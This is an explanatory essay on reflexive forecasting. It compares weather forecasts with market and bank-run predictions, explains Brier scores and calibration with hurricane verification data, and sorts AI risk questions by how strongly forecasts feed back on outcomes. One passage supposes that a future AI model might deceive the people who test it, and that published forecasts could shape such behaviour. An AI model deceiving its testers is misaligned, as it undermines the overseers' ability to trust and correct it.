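# Which AI Risk Questions Can Be Forecast Like Weather and Which React to the Forecast Like Markets

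## What makes a forecast target like weather or like a market

A forecast is an estimate of how likely a future event is or how large some quantity will be. People now make many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), including how well AI systems will score on tests next year, how much companies will spend on the computers that run them, when a parliament will pass a law about them, and how likely they are to cause a disaster. Weather and markets are both hard to forecast, but for different reasons. Forecasting rain has no effect on whether it falls, but an announcement about tomorrow's share prices can move them today.

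A forecast target is the event or quantity that a forecast is about, worded so that people can later check the outcome. "US unemployment will be above 8% in December 2028" qualifies, but "AI will transform the economy" is too vague to check. A question is reflexive if forecasts about it affect its outcome. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes that outcome less likely.

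### A bank run and a traffic jam

The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the idea with an invented bank. The bank is solvent, meaning that it owns more than it owes, but like any bank it doesn't keep enough cash to repay every depositor at once. Some factory workers hear a rumour that it cannot pay and queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and within two days the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about its return.

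Merton's definition is narrower than the one above because it requires the original belief to be false. For judging forecasts, it is enough that the forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely. A warning that raises a bank's chance of failure from 20% to 25% is self-fulfilling to that extent, even if the bank was already weak and even if it survives.

Merton also saw that whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right all along. It is difficult to tell afterwards whether the rumour caused the failure, since many banks fail because they really are insolvent. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) proposes a counterfactual test of whether the bank would have survived if its depositors had believed something else. Nobody can observe that alternative for the 1932 failures, so economic historians check whether a bank's earlier accounts and outside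 shocks to the economy predict its failure. Panic remains a plausible explanation for the failures that those facts cannot predict.

Self-defeating forecasts are just as common. A radio station warns of a jam on the ring road at eight o'clock, enough drivers take another route, and at eight the ring road is clear. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reverse case, in which a service predicts light traffic on a route and drivers fill it. Any table of hits and misses will count the radio station's warning as a miss, though it was sound when broadcast and helped listeners.

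### Why weather is hard anyway

Chaos in the atmosphere limits weather forecasts, regardless of how people respond to them. Two atmospheric states that differ by less than any instrument can measure will drift apart until they are no more alike than two random days of the same season. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the belief that detailed forecasts must fail after about two weeks to that figure.

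If errors in a weather forecast always doubled every five days, each halving of the error in the starting measurements would extend the forecast by five days, without limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "butterfly effect" in a strict sense that rules this out. Smaller errors grow faster because they spread from the smallest and fastest motions of the air into large weather systems, so each improvement in the measurements adds less time than the one before.

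AI has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast. The newest weather models learn from about forty years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that these models forecast well but don't show the butterfly effect at all. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn how those motions affect large systems without reproducing their fast-growing errors. When the team ran a version of one such model, Pangu-Weather, that moves forward one hour at a time instead of twenty-four, something like the butterfly effect appeared and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for forecasts from dates in 2020, using knowledge of the weather that followed, and those forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days. It is unknown whether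 anyone can find such starting conditions in advance.

The two-week figure may well be too low. But the dispute is entirely about measurement, computing and physics, and improving a forecast doesn't change the atmosphere it predicts.

### One hurricane, two kinds of target

Some weather-related outcomes react to the forecast, but a hurricane's path does not. Forecasters measure track error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. *Hurricane Forecasting* (Willoughby, Rappaport and Marks, 2007) reports that this error had shrunk by 1–2% a year in the Atlantic over about fifty years of records.

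A hurricane's death toll, unlike its track, depends on the forecast, because people who hear the warning leave. From 1970 to 2004, hurricanes killed a little over 20 people a year in the United States. Willoughby and colleagues estimate that with the forecasts and warnings of 1950 and the population of the early 2000s, the figure would have been about 200. That implies a reduction of about 90%, or about two thirds if the roughly 1,500 deaths of 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, are included. Forecasters correctly predicted Katrina's landfall 60 hours ahead, but the death toll was still terrible, so anyone trying to predict the toll has to predict the evacuation as well as the storm.

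Deaths fell far more in Bangladesh. *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* puts the deaths at more than 300,000 from the 1970 cyclone, 3,500 from Cyclone Sidr in 2007 and about 20 from Cyclone Amphan in 2020. The country founded a programme to spread cyclone warnings in 1972. Forecasts don't explain the whole fall, because the storms differed and warnings save few lives where people have nowhere to go. The government had also been building shelters since the 1960s, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*.

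A hurricane's death toll responds strongly to the forecast, its property damage responds somewhat, and its track does not respond at all. Houses cannot be moved out of the storm's way, and Willoughby and colleagues could find no clear effect of forecasts on damage. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, did find one in later data on the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection before landfall. Where the forecast wind speed was 10 metres per second too low, damage in a county was $220 million higher than under a perfect forecast of the same wind.

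### Three obstacles in markets

"Markets are unpredictable" bundles together several difficulties, and an AI question may have one of them without the others.

The most direct way a forecast can affect a market is by moving the price. Suppose an analyst with a large following predicts that a share now priced at $100 will be worth $120 in a month. Readers buy, and the price jumps to $115. The share is now more likely to reach $120, at least for a while, but most of the predicted gain is gone for anyone who buys after the jump. So whether a forecast makes itself more or less likely to come true can depend on whether it predicts the price or the profit still to be made.

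Competition can undermine a market forecast even if nobody publishes it. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that stable price patterns are unlikely to last, because investors who find them trade on them and the trading removes them. UC San Diego's *Getting an Edge in today’s Financial Markets is Possible* gives the example of investment companies that flew helicopters over oil reserves to estimate how much oil they held, which gave the companies an advantage until others copied the method. By contrast, a pressure pattern that predicts rain continues to predict it no matter how many meteorologists know about it.

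Market traders also have to guess what other traders will guess. The economist John Maynard Keynes likened professional investing to a newspaper competition, in a passage that Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’* quotes. Entrants choose the six prettiest faces from 100 photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Each entrant has to predict what the others will choose, rather than pick the faces they find prettiest or think most people find prettiest, because the other entrants are making the same calculation. A trader who plans to sell next week is in the same position, so studying the company helps only as far as other traders will care about the findings.

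The second obstacle is small for a parliamentary vote on an AI bill, because there is no trading profit for rivals to use up. The first may be large if a forecast that the bill will pass mobilizes its opponents.

### Soros on reflexivity, and an objection

The investor George Soros built a general theory from such cases. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) argues that people in a situation try both to understand it, which he calls the cognitive function of thought, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but saying "I love you" affects the other person, whose response may change the speaker's feelings and so whether the sentence is true. In finance, this feedback runs through prices. A company with overvalued shares can issue new ones at the inflated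 price and so raise its earnings per share for a time, which means the price has helped produce the earnings it was supposed to reflect.

Soros concludes that where such loops operate, and people's views are always partly mistaken, probabilities cannot capture the uncertainty of the future. The philosopher Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and equilibria*, replies that standard economic theory already has the tools to describe these loops. It can describe a bank run as a situation with multiple equilibria, which are outcomes that sustain themselves once people expect them. Either everyone leaves their money in, or everyone takes it out. The theory can also describe cascades, in which people copy those who acted before them. On Guala's account, the information needed to find the equilibria and the tipping points between them is sometimes missing.

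If Soros is right, a probability for a strongly reflexive event is close to meaningless, whereas on Guala's view it makes sense, but the forecaster needs to know more about who will react and how. Guala's view seems the better starting point, if only because people react to hurricane warnings in regular ways. Still, knowing that a tipping point exists hardly helps a forecaster who doesn't know where it is.

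### What reflexive does not mean

Some reflexive questions are easy to forecast. British drivers keep to the left because each expects the others to, an example that Biggs uses for another purpose, and predicting that they will takes no skill. Feedback can also make a forecast more accurate. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* reproduces a table by the sociologist Richard Henshel that separates forecasts of direction from forecasts of an exact number. Suppose a central bank forecasts higher inflation. Workers ask for larger raises and companies put up prices, which makes a forecast of a rise more likely to come true, but inflation may overshoot a forecast of exactly 4%. If the government and the central bank act against inflation and their action outweighs these effects, both forecasts become less accurate. Forecasters can sometimes allow for the reaction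 by looking for a number that will still be correct once it is published.

A target is reflexive if publishing a different number, with everything else unchanged, would lead to a different outcome. A human cause is not enough to make it reflexive. Human error causes most road accidents, yet Soros himself lists them among the things that statistics handle well. Drivers do not brake differently because someone published an estimate of next year's national accident total.

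### A matter of degree

The answer to that test is seldom a plain yes or no. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple model for the self-fulfilling case:

true probability after publication = α × forecast + (1 − α) × probability without the forecast

A rule of this kind, which gives the true probability for each possible forecast, is called a response function. Its slope, here α, is the feedback strength, or how far the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. Suppose an event has a 20% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and a forecaster publishes 60%. The chance stays at 20% if α is 0, as for rain, but rises to 24% if α is 0.1 and to 40% if α is 0.5. This model leaves out self-defeating forecasts, which need a negative slope. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls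 a target forecast-invariant if its probabilities are the same whatever the forecast, which is the weather end, where the slope is zero.

The strength of the feedback depends on the forecast's audience as well as its subject. A traffic app can clear a motorway if most drivers use it, but not if only fifty do. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1928 thesis Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss, had in mind economic forecasts published "with authority and reach". A forecast that nobody sees changes nothing, but a private forecast can change the outcome if a powerful reader, such as a finance minister, acts on it. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) distinguishes acting on a private prediction from the public's reaction to an announcement.

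How much a target reacts to a forecast also depends on how much time people have to respond. Nobody can influence tomorrow's rain, but people have a little influence over the rainfall of the 2080s because, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out, climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather. Similarly, an AI question with a deadline next week may leave no time for a reaction that would be strong over five years.

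### The AI questions to be sorted

One question about capabilities is what score the best AI system will reach by a given date on a named benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. A forecast cannot immediately make a system more capable, but it can influence what developers work on and what investors fund. Questions about investment seem more like markets, since people use forecasts of demand to decide how many data centres to build. Forecasting share prices involves all three market obstacles at once. Jobs respond more slowly, though an employer who expects AI to take over a task may stop hiring for it before any system can do the work.

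A handful of people control release dates and laws. A company can bring a launch forward because it expects a rival's, and legislators can drop a bill that everyone says is doomed. Accidents and attacks look more like hurricane deaths, because people who believe a warning take precautions. Unlike hurricanes, however, attackers can read the warning too. For a catastrophe, such as the death of a large part of humanity, forecasters also have no series of past cases to check themselves against, and the forecast is itself one of the main arguments for precautions.

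Unlike the strength of a bridge, the behaviour of AI models, such as whether a future model will deceive the people who test it, could change in response to forecasts. Developers train models on text that includes predictions of how AI will behave, and models can read forecasts when they are in use. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, argues that artificial systems can be reflexive under certain conditions. An agent could qualify if it pursues a goal among other agents and revises its own picture of the world as it goes, whereas a thermostat does not because it reacts to the temperature by a fixed rule.

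## How forecasting skill is measured

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, neither rain nor a dry day proves the forecast wrong. Only a large set of such forecasts can show whether it rains about 30% of the time when this forecaster says it will. Meteorologists call checking forecasts against outcomes "verification", and they have argued about how to do it since the nineteenth century.

In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of a series of "tornado" or "no tornado" forecasts had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the criticism that soon followed. Finley's percentage is misleading because tornadoes are rare. If one strikes in 2% of cases, someone who always says "no tornado" will be right 98% of the time.

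### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that scoring systems were corrupting the forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to have them state probabilities, and to score those by their squared distance from what happened:

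Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the numbers in the 1950 paper are twice as large as today's.)

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The score to expect is

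p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The announcement affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% but announces 100% to look decisive should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21. The argument assumes that announcing q does not change p, which is true of rain but not of a reflexive question.

### Calibration and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score has three parts. To find them, put all the forecasts of 10% in one group, all those of 20% in another and so on, and count how often the event happened in each group. The formula, which also appears in JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, is

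Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

where

- calibration error = average of (stated probability − frequency in the group)²
- resolution = average of (frequency in the group − overall frequency)²
- uncertainty = overall frequency × (1 − overall frequency)

The averages cover all the forecasts, so larger groups count for more. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Resolution has a minus sign because it lowers the score, and lower scores are better.

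Two forecasters each give probabilities for the same 100 events, 30 of which happen. Forecaster A says 30% every time, so A is perfectly calibrated but has not separated likely events from unlikely ones. Forecaster B says 10% for 60 events, of which 6 happen, and 60% for the other 40, of which 24 happen. B is also perfectly calibrated, and B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06.

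Forecaster C sorts the questions as B does but says 0% where B says 10% and 100% where B says 60%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

C knows as much as B about which events are likely, but overconfidence gives C a worse score than A, who knows nothing about the individual questions. C's fault is easier to fix than A's, because anyone who has seen C's record can read C's 100% as 60%, while no relabelling would help A. One of Brier's examples, a series of 85 rain forecasts, looks a lot like C's. Rain fell in only about half of the cases with a forecast of 80% or more, but in 7% of those with a forecast below 20%.

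### Skill depends on the baseline

B's 0.15 means little until one knows how hard the questions were. A skill score compares it with the score of a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could have followed:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Against a baseline forecast of 30% on every question, B's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 29%. A's skill is zero, and C's is about −5%.

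Nobody knew that 30% of the questions would come true until they had settled, a problem Brier also noticed, so a real baseline has to use the frequency in past records. If only 10% of similar questions came true in the past, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.25 on these 100 questions, and B's skill rises to 40% with no change in B's forecasts. If a betting market on the same questions had a Brier score of 0.14, B's skill against the market would be −7%. B's forecasts would then be more accurate than the historical frequency but less accurate than the market, and a reader who can look up the market price would not need them.

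For quantities, the usual baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". Suppose the best AI system scores 50% on a benchmark and the record has been rising by 10 points a year. A forecaster predicts 57% for next year, and the result is 61%. The forecast missed by 4 points, "no change" by 11 and the trend by 1, so the forecaster beat "no change" but not the trend. Beating "no change" shows little skill when a quantity is moving this fast.

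The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, applies the same formula to track error. Its baseline, CLIPER5, projects a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, without using current atmospheric conditions. Critics have called this a poor measure of how hard the storms were to forecast and would prefer an average of several weather models. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) answer in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that in 1990–2009 CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the official forecasts' errors one day ahead. At five days, they explained only 23%.

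The choice of baseline can change whether a forecast's skill is positive or negative. Based on the errors that Cangialosi and colleagues list for two-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, the centre's skill was 74% against CLIPER5, 18% against one of the standard model averages and −19% against Google DeepMind's AI model.

### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a forecast and the moment it is about. The table shows average track errors for the 2025 Atlantic season at six lead times, converted to kilometres from the figures of Cangialosi and colleagues. The three errors in each row cover the same forecasts, and skill is relative to CLIPER5.

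| Lead time | Forecasts | CLIPER5 error | Official error | DeepMind error | Official skill | DeepMind skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 193 | 76 km | 38 km | 36 km | 50% | 52% |
| 1 day | 170 | 164 km | 58 km | 49 km | 65% | 70% |
| 2 days | 135 | 354 km | 91 km | 77 km | 74% | 78% |
| 3 days | 103 | 544 km | 151 km | 123 km | 72% | 77% |
| 4 days | 78 | 699 km | 211 km | 207 km | 70% | 70% |
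| 5 days | 59 | 794 km | 312 km | 321 km | 61% | 60% |

Errors grow with lead time, but skill is highest at two days. Over 12 hours a storm mostly keeps moving as it was, so the baseline, CLIPER5, is hard to beat. After two days CLIPER5 is very inaccurate, while the forecasters are still quite good. By five days the forecasters' own errors have grown enough to reduce their advantage.

A single average over all lead times would hide this pattern and favor people who forecast late. In a contest about next year's AI products, someone who enters 95% the day before a question closes will usually get a better Brier score than someone who entered 80% eleven months earlier, though the earlier forecast may have taken far more skill.

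Whether DeepMind's model beat the official forecast depends on the lead time. In the Atlantic, the model was more accurate up to three days ahead, and the two were about equally accurate after that. In the eastern Pacific, they were about equally accurate for the first day and a half, but at five days the model's error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's.

### The hurricane record

Hurricane forecasting is about the best example of forecasting skill that people have measured and improved. Cangialosi and colleagues estimate that errors in Atlantic track forecasts one to three days ahead fell by about 75% over the past couple of decades. That is much faster than the 1–2% a year that Willoughby, Rappaport and Marks found in older records. In 2024, the official track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane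 Season*).

Wind speed is harder to predict, and the 2025 season shows why error and skill should be reported separately. The centre's five-day wind forecasts for the Atlantic that season were off by an average of 20.4 knots, 50% more than the 13.6-knot average of the previous five years. But an unusually high share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened very fast, and the wind-speed baseline's errors grew by 90%. Skill therefore rose from 32% to 46%, probably the highest the forecasters had ever achieved.

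The centre also publishes the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, so its calibration can be checked directly. It made 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. Disturbances given a 10–30% chance of becoming cyclones within seven days did so more often than forecast.

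Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (August 2026) reported that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's cyclone model produced three-day forecasts as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The company equated this gain with about a decade of ordinary progress. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepMind's method with the main European physics-based system on later storms, from 2025, and found that DeepMind's gave better probability forecasts of location for 90% of them.

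The models' weakness is in estimating their own uncertainty. They run many forecasts of the same storm, called an ensemble, and the spread between the runs should show how uncertain the forecast is. Chalumeau and colleagues found remaining problems with both storm intensity and spread. DeepMind's next model had slightly smaller errors in track and intensity, but the tests in *WeatherNext 3* (2026) showed that its ensembles tended to have too little spread, even less than its predecessor's. Forecaster C had the same fault, sorting well but with too much confidence.

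By early September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The Atlantic comparison rests on few storms. Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) gives the final Atlantic count as 10 named storms, only one of which became a hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate people from AI, because the centre's forecasters have had AI models among their tools since 2025.

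### Why hurricanes are easy to score

Meteorologists can keep such records because hurricanes supply many similar cases whose outcomes are known quickly. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, fewer than usual, and each gave up to eight predicted positions for a storm over the next five days. The center's *Forecast Verification* page has a file of individual errors going back to 1970.

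The criteria are also clear. A forecast counts only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it predicted for. Analysts then measure the error against a track they reconstruct after the storm. The reconstruction involves judgement and can be 8–16 km from where the eye was, but that is small compared with a three-day error of 150 km. Lastly, the storm takes the same path whatever the centre publishes.

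Few questions about AI have all of these advantages. For the question "Will an AI system cause a major cyberattack by 2030?", there is no long series of similar cases, the answer may take years, people will dispute the words "major" and "cause", and defenders may act on the forecast. Forecasting the top score on a named benchmark next quarter is much more like forecasting a hurricane's track.

### Luck in small samples

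Suppose that forecasters A and B from the example above answer only five questions. B gives 10% to three of them and 60% to the other two, and these probabilities are exactly right. A, who has no skill and says 30% to everything, still gets the better Brier score about 29% of the time. This happens if neither of the 60% events occurs, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, or if just one of them occurs along with at least one of the 10% events, which adds another 13%.

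B's expected lead reaches twice its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, after around 50 questions of this kind. With 100 questions, A's chance of winning is well under 1%. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they often are not. The 59 five-day forecasts in the hurricane table come from at most eleven named storms, and two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the official forecasters' 9 km advantage at five days could easily be luck.

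Picking out winners afterwards makes it harder to tell skill from luck. If 64 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, two of them should get all five right, and press coverage will focus on those two. The meteorologist Stephenson advises working out what scores unskilled forecasters would get by chance before deciding whether a good score is impressive.

One storm, such as the February 2026 blizzard in New York, cannot settle whether AI forecasts better than traditional models. Sutherland (2026), in *How AI Beat the Old Guard*, counted the blizzard as a win for AI because, five days ahead, the European weather centre's AI model showed heavy snow for the city while its physics-based model showed no storm. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion because an older US model had consistently predicted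 a major hit while AI forecasts were less certain. Both accounts can be accurate, since they compare AI with different baselines.

Skill is even harder to measure on rare events. If a series of independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, a careless forecaster who says 0% gets a better score than a careful one who says 1% whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 99% of the time. Even over 50 questions, there is about a 60% chance that none of the events happens and the careless forecaster gets the better total score.

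By the same arithmetic, if an event had a 10% chance each time, 30 cases in a row without it would have a probability of about 4%. Such a run would therefore cast doubt on a 10% forecast. Casting similar doubt on a 1% forecast takes about 300 cases. Nobody will ever have that many cases for a catastrophe that would happen at most once, so a forecaster's record on other questions is only indirect evidence about their forecast of it.

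### Skill and usefulness

A forecast can be skilful but useless. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three senses of "good": consistency, or whether forecasters publish what they believe; quality, or how well forecasts match outcomes; and value, or how much decision makers gain by using them. The JWGFVR guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but helps almost nobody. A model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots does badly on most standard scores, yet it may be very useful to someone writing the public forecast.

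A forecast's value depends partly on the costs of the decision it informs. If each event in the earlier 100 questions would do $100,000 of damage unless a property owner pays for protection beforehand, it makes sense to pay when the event's probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by $100,000.

- If protection costs $20,000, the threshold is 20%. A reader of A's forecasts protects every time and spends $2 million. A reader of B's protects 40 times for $800,000 and suffers six unprotected events for $600,000, which comes to $1.4 million. B's forecasts are worth $600,000 more than A's.
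- If protection costs $5,000, the threshold is 5%. Both forecasters are above it on every question, so both readers always protect and spend $500,000. B's 29% skill is worth nothing here.

The second case resembles many cheap safety measures, where the right choice is the same whether the forecast probability is 10% or 60%. Which forecaster is better calibrated may then make no difference to the decision. When the stakes are high and protection is expensive, a modest gain in resolution may be very valuable.

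Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions. In the example above, protection reduced the damage without changing whether the event happened, so both forecasters' scores stayed meaningful. If protection had prevented the events, B's 60% forecasts would have looked badly calibrated, much as the radio station's traffic warning counted as a miss even though it was well-founded.

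## How a published forecast changes its own outcome

In the 1920s, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, many economists hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that any public economic forecast with enough authority to matter would change what people did and so falsify itself. Better statistics could not solve this problem, which he thought affected forecasts of social events in general but not forecasts of natural ones.

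A forecaster can try to allow for the public's reaction, but people will react to the adjusted forecast too. If a forecast of 4% inflation would push inflation to 5%, the forecaster can publish 5% instead. That forecast may then push inflation to perhaps 5.5%, and it isn't clear that further adjustments would ever produce a forecast that matches the outcome.

### The reply of 1954

Two works published in 1954 argued that the cycle of forecast and reaction can end. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. If producers expect a crop's price to rise sharply, they plant more, and the extra supply keeps the price from rising as far as they expected. The economist Herbert Simon studied elections, where voters may shift to the candidate who leads the polls (the bandwagon effect) or to the one who trails (the underdog effect).

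Anyone can repeat their argument by drawing a square graph, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting true probability on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the true probability equals the forecast. Any response function starts on the left edge, where every point is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where every point is on or below it. If the curve stays inside the square and has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it.

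The argument assumes only that the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the probability. It works for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts, however strong the reaction. So Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast can falsify it, but it doesn't follow that every published forecast is false. Grunberg later maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts.

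An election shows how this works. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* has a simple model of supporters who stay at home when their candidate looks certain to win:

true probability = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × original probability, where w = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

A more extreme forecast makes the race closer. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning before any forecast is published. Publishing 80% makes some supporters complacent and cuts the chance to 69%. Publishing 69% worries them and raises it back to 76%. A forecast of about 73% produces a chance of about 73%.

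Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. *On the Predictability of Economic Events* (Jordan, 1980) examines the question in a general model of people who trade under uncertainty. Its main result is that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. This restriction is awkward because forecasters usually try to improve by using more data.

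### Case 1: revisions that settle

Suppose that people take more care the more dangerous a year looks, so that the chance of some accident is

true probability = 0.6 − 0.5 × forecast

The feedback strength is −0.5, so each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the true probability by half a point. A forecaster first publishes 60%, which would be the risk if everyone believed there was none. People take precautions, and the risk falls to 30%. The forecaster revises to 30%, people relax, and the risk rises to 45%. Further revisions give 37.5%, then about 41%, then about 39%, eventually settling at 40%. A forecaster who knew the formula could have found 40% at once by solving q = 0.6 − 0.5q.

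Each revision multiplies the forecast's distance from 40% by the feedback strength, so the revisions approach the self-consistent forecast if the feedback strength is between −1 and 1. Here the forecast starts 20 points too high, then is 10 too low, 5 too high and 2.5 too low. If the formula were 0.8 − forecast, the self-consistent forecast would still be 40%, but the forecaster would go from 60% to 20% and back to 60% forever. The pencil argument shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that repeated revision will find it. Smaller revisions can help. In this case, moving halfway from 60% to 20% gives 40%.

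Moderate self-fulfilling feedback is less of a problem. In the model from the first section, where the forecast pulls the probability towards itself by a fraction α, the self-consistent forecast is the probability without any forecast, as long as α is below 1. In the earlier example, where α was 0.5 and a forecast of 60% raised a 20% chance to 40%, repeatedly revising the forecast to match the current chance lowers that chance to 30%, then 25%, and eventually 20%.

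The response function is hard to know. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know how every part of the market works, including how much producers will believe the forecast. The self-consistent forecast changes with the degree of belief. If people in the accident example react only half as strongly as the forecaster assumes, the self-consistent forecast is 48%, and publishing 40% leads to a true risk of 50%.

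Trial and error works without such knowledge, but each round of revision requires enough similar cases to estimate a frequency. Nobody can tell from one accident-free year whether the risk was 30% or 45%. People also have to keep reacting to the forecast in the same way throughout.

### Case 2: two correct forecasts

Suppose Merton's depositors have a 10% chance of starting a bank run if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would then be correct.

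The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. A forecaster who gives many such banks a 90% chance of a run will see nine in ten of them suffer one, and will look perfectly calibrated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken self-confirming forecasts to echo chambers, because the data they produce contain no evidence against them. Nobody observes how the same banks would have fared under a 10% forecast.

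The first forecast determines which of the two comes true, and a 10-point difference in it can change the outcome by 80 points. A forecaster who starts at 45% sees runs at 10% of the banks and revises to 10%, while one who starts at 55% sees runs at 90% of them and revises to 90%.

When more than one forecast would be accurate if published, the forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds, and most people would prefer the one that leads to fewer bank runs. A forecaster who publishes 10% for that reason is still telling the truth, but is also choosing how likely a bank run will be.

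Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a version of the bank run without a jump:

true probability = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9), where q is the forecast

This response function crosses the diagonal at 10%, 60% and 90%. The feedback strength is about 0.4 at the lowest crossing and 0.6 at the highest, so revisions that begin near either one settle there. At 60% it is about 1.2, and revisions move away. If the newspaper publishes 55%, the true risk is 54%, and repeated corrections lead down to 10%. If it publishes 65%, the true risk is 66%, and they lead up to 90%. A published forecast of exactly 60% would be correct, but 60% is also one of the tipping points that Guala thought forecasters ought to look for. A small error in locating it can lead to a large error in forecasting the bank's risk.

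### Case 3: no correct forecast

Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of causing a serious accident, but a regulator will step in and cut the risk to 10% if the published forecast reaches 30%. Any forecast below 30% is too low because the regulator does nothing and the risk stays at 60%, while any forecast of 30% or more is too high because the risk falls to 10%. A forecaster who keeps revising the forecast to match the resulting risk will alternate between 60% and 10% indefinitely.

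In the drawing, the response function stays at 60%, above the diagonal, then jumps down to 10%, below the diagonal, without touching it. (In case 2 the jump caused no problem, because the line met the diagonal on both sides of the jump.) *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives the example of officials who order social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, which prevents those cases. The paper calls this bind the prophet's dilemma.

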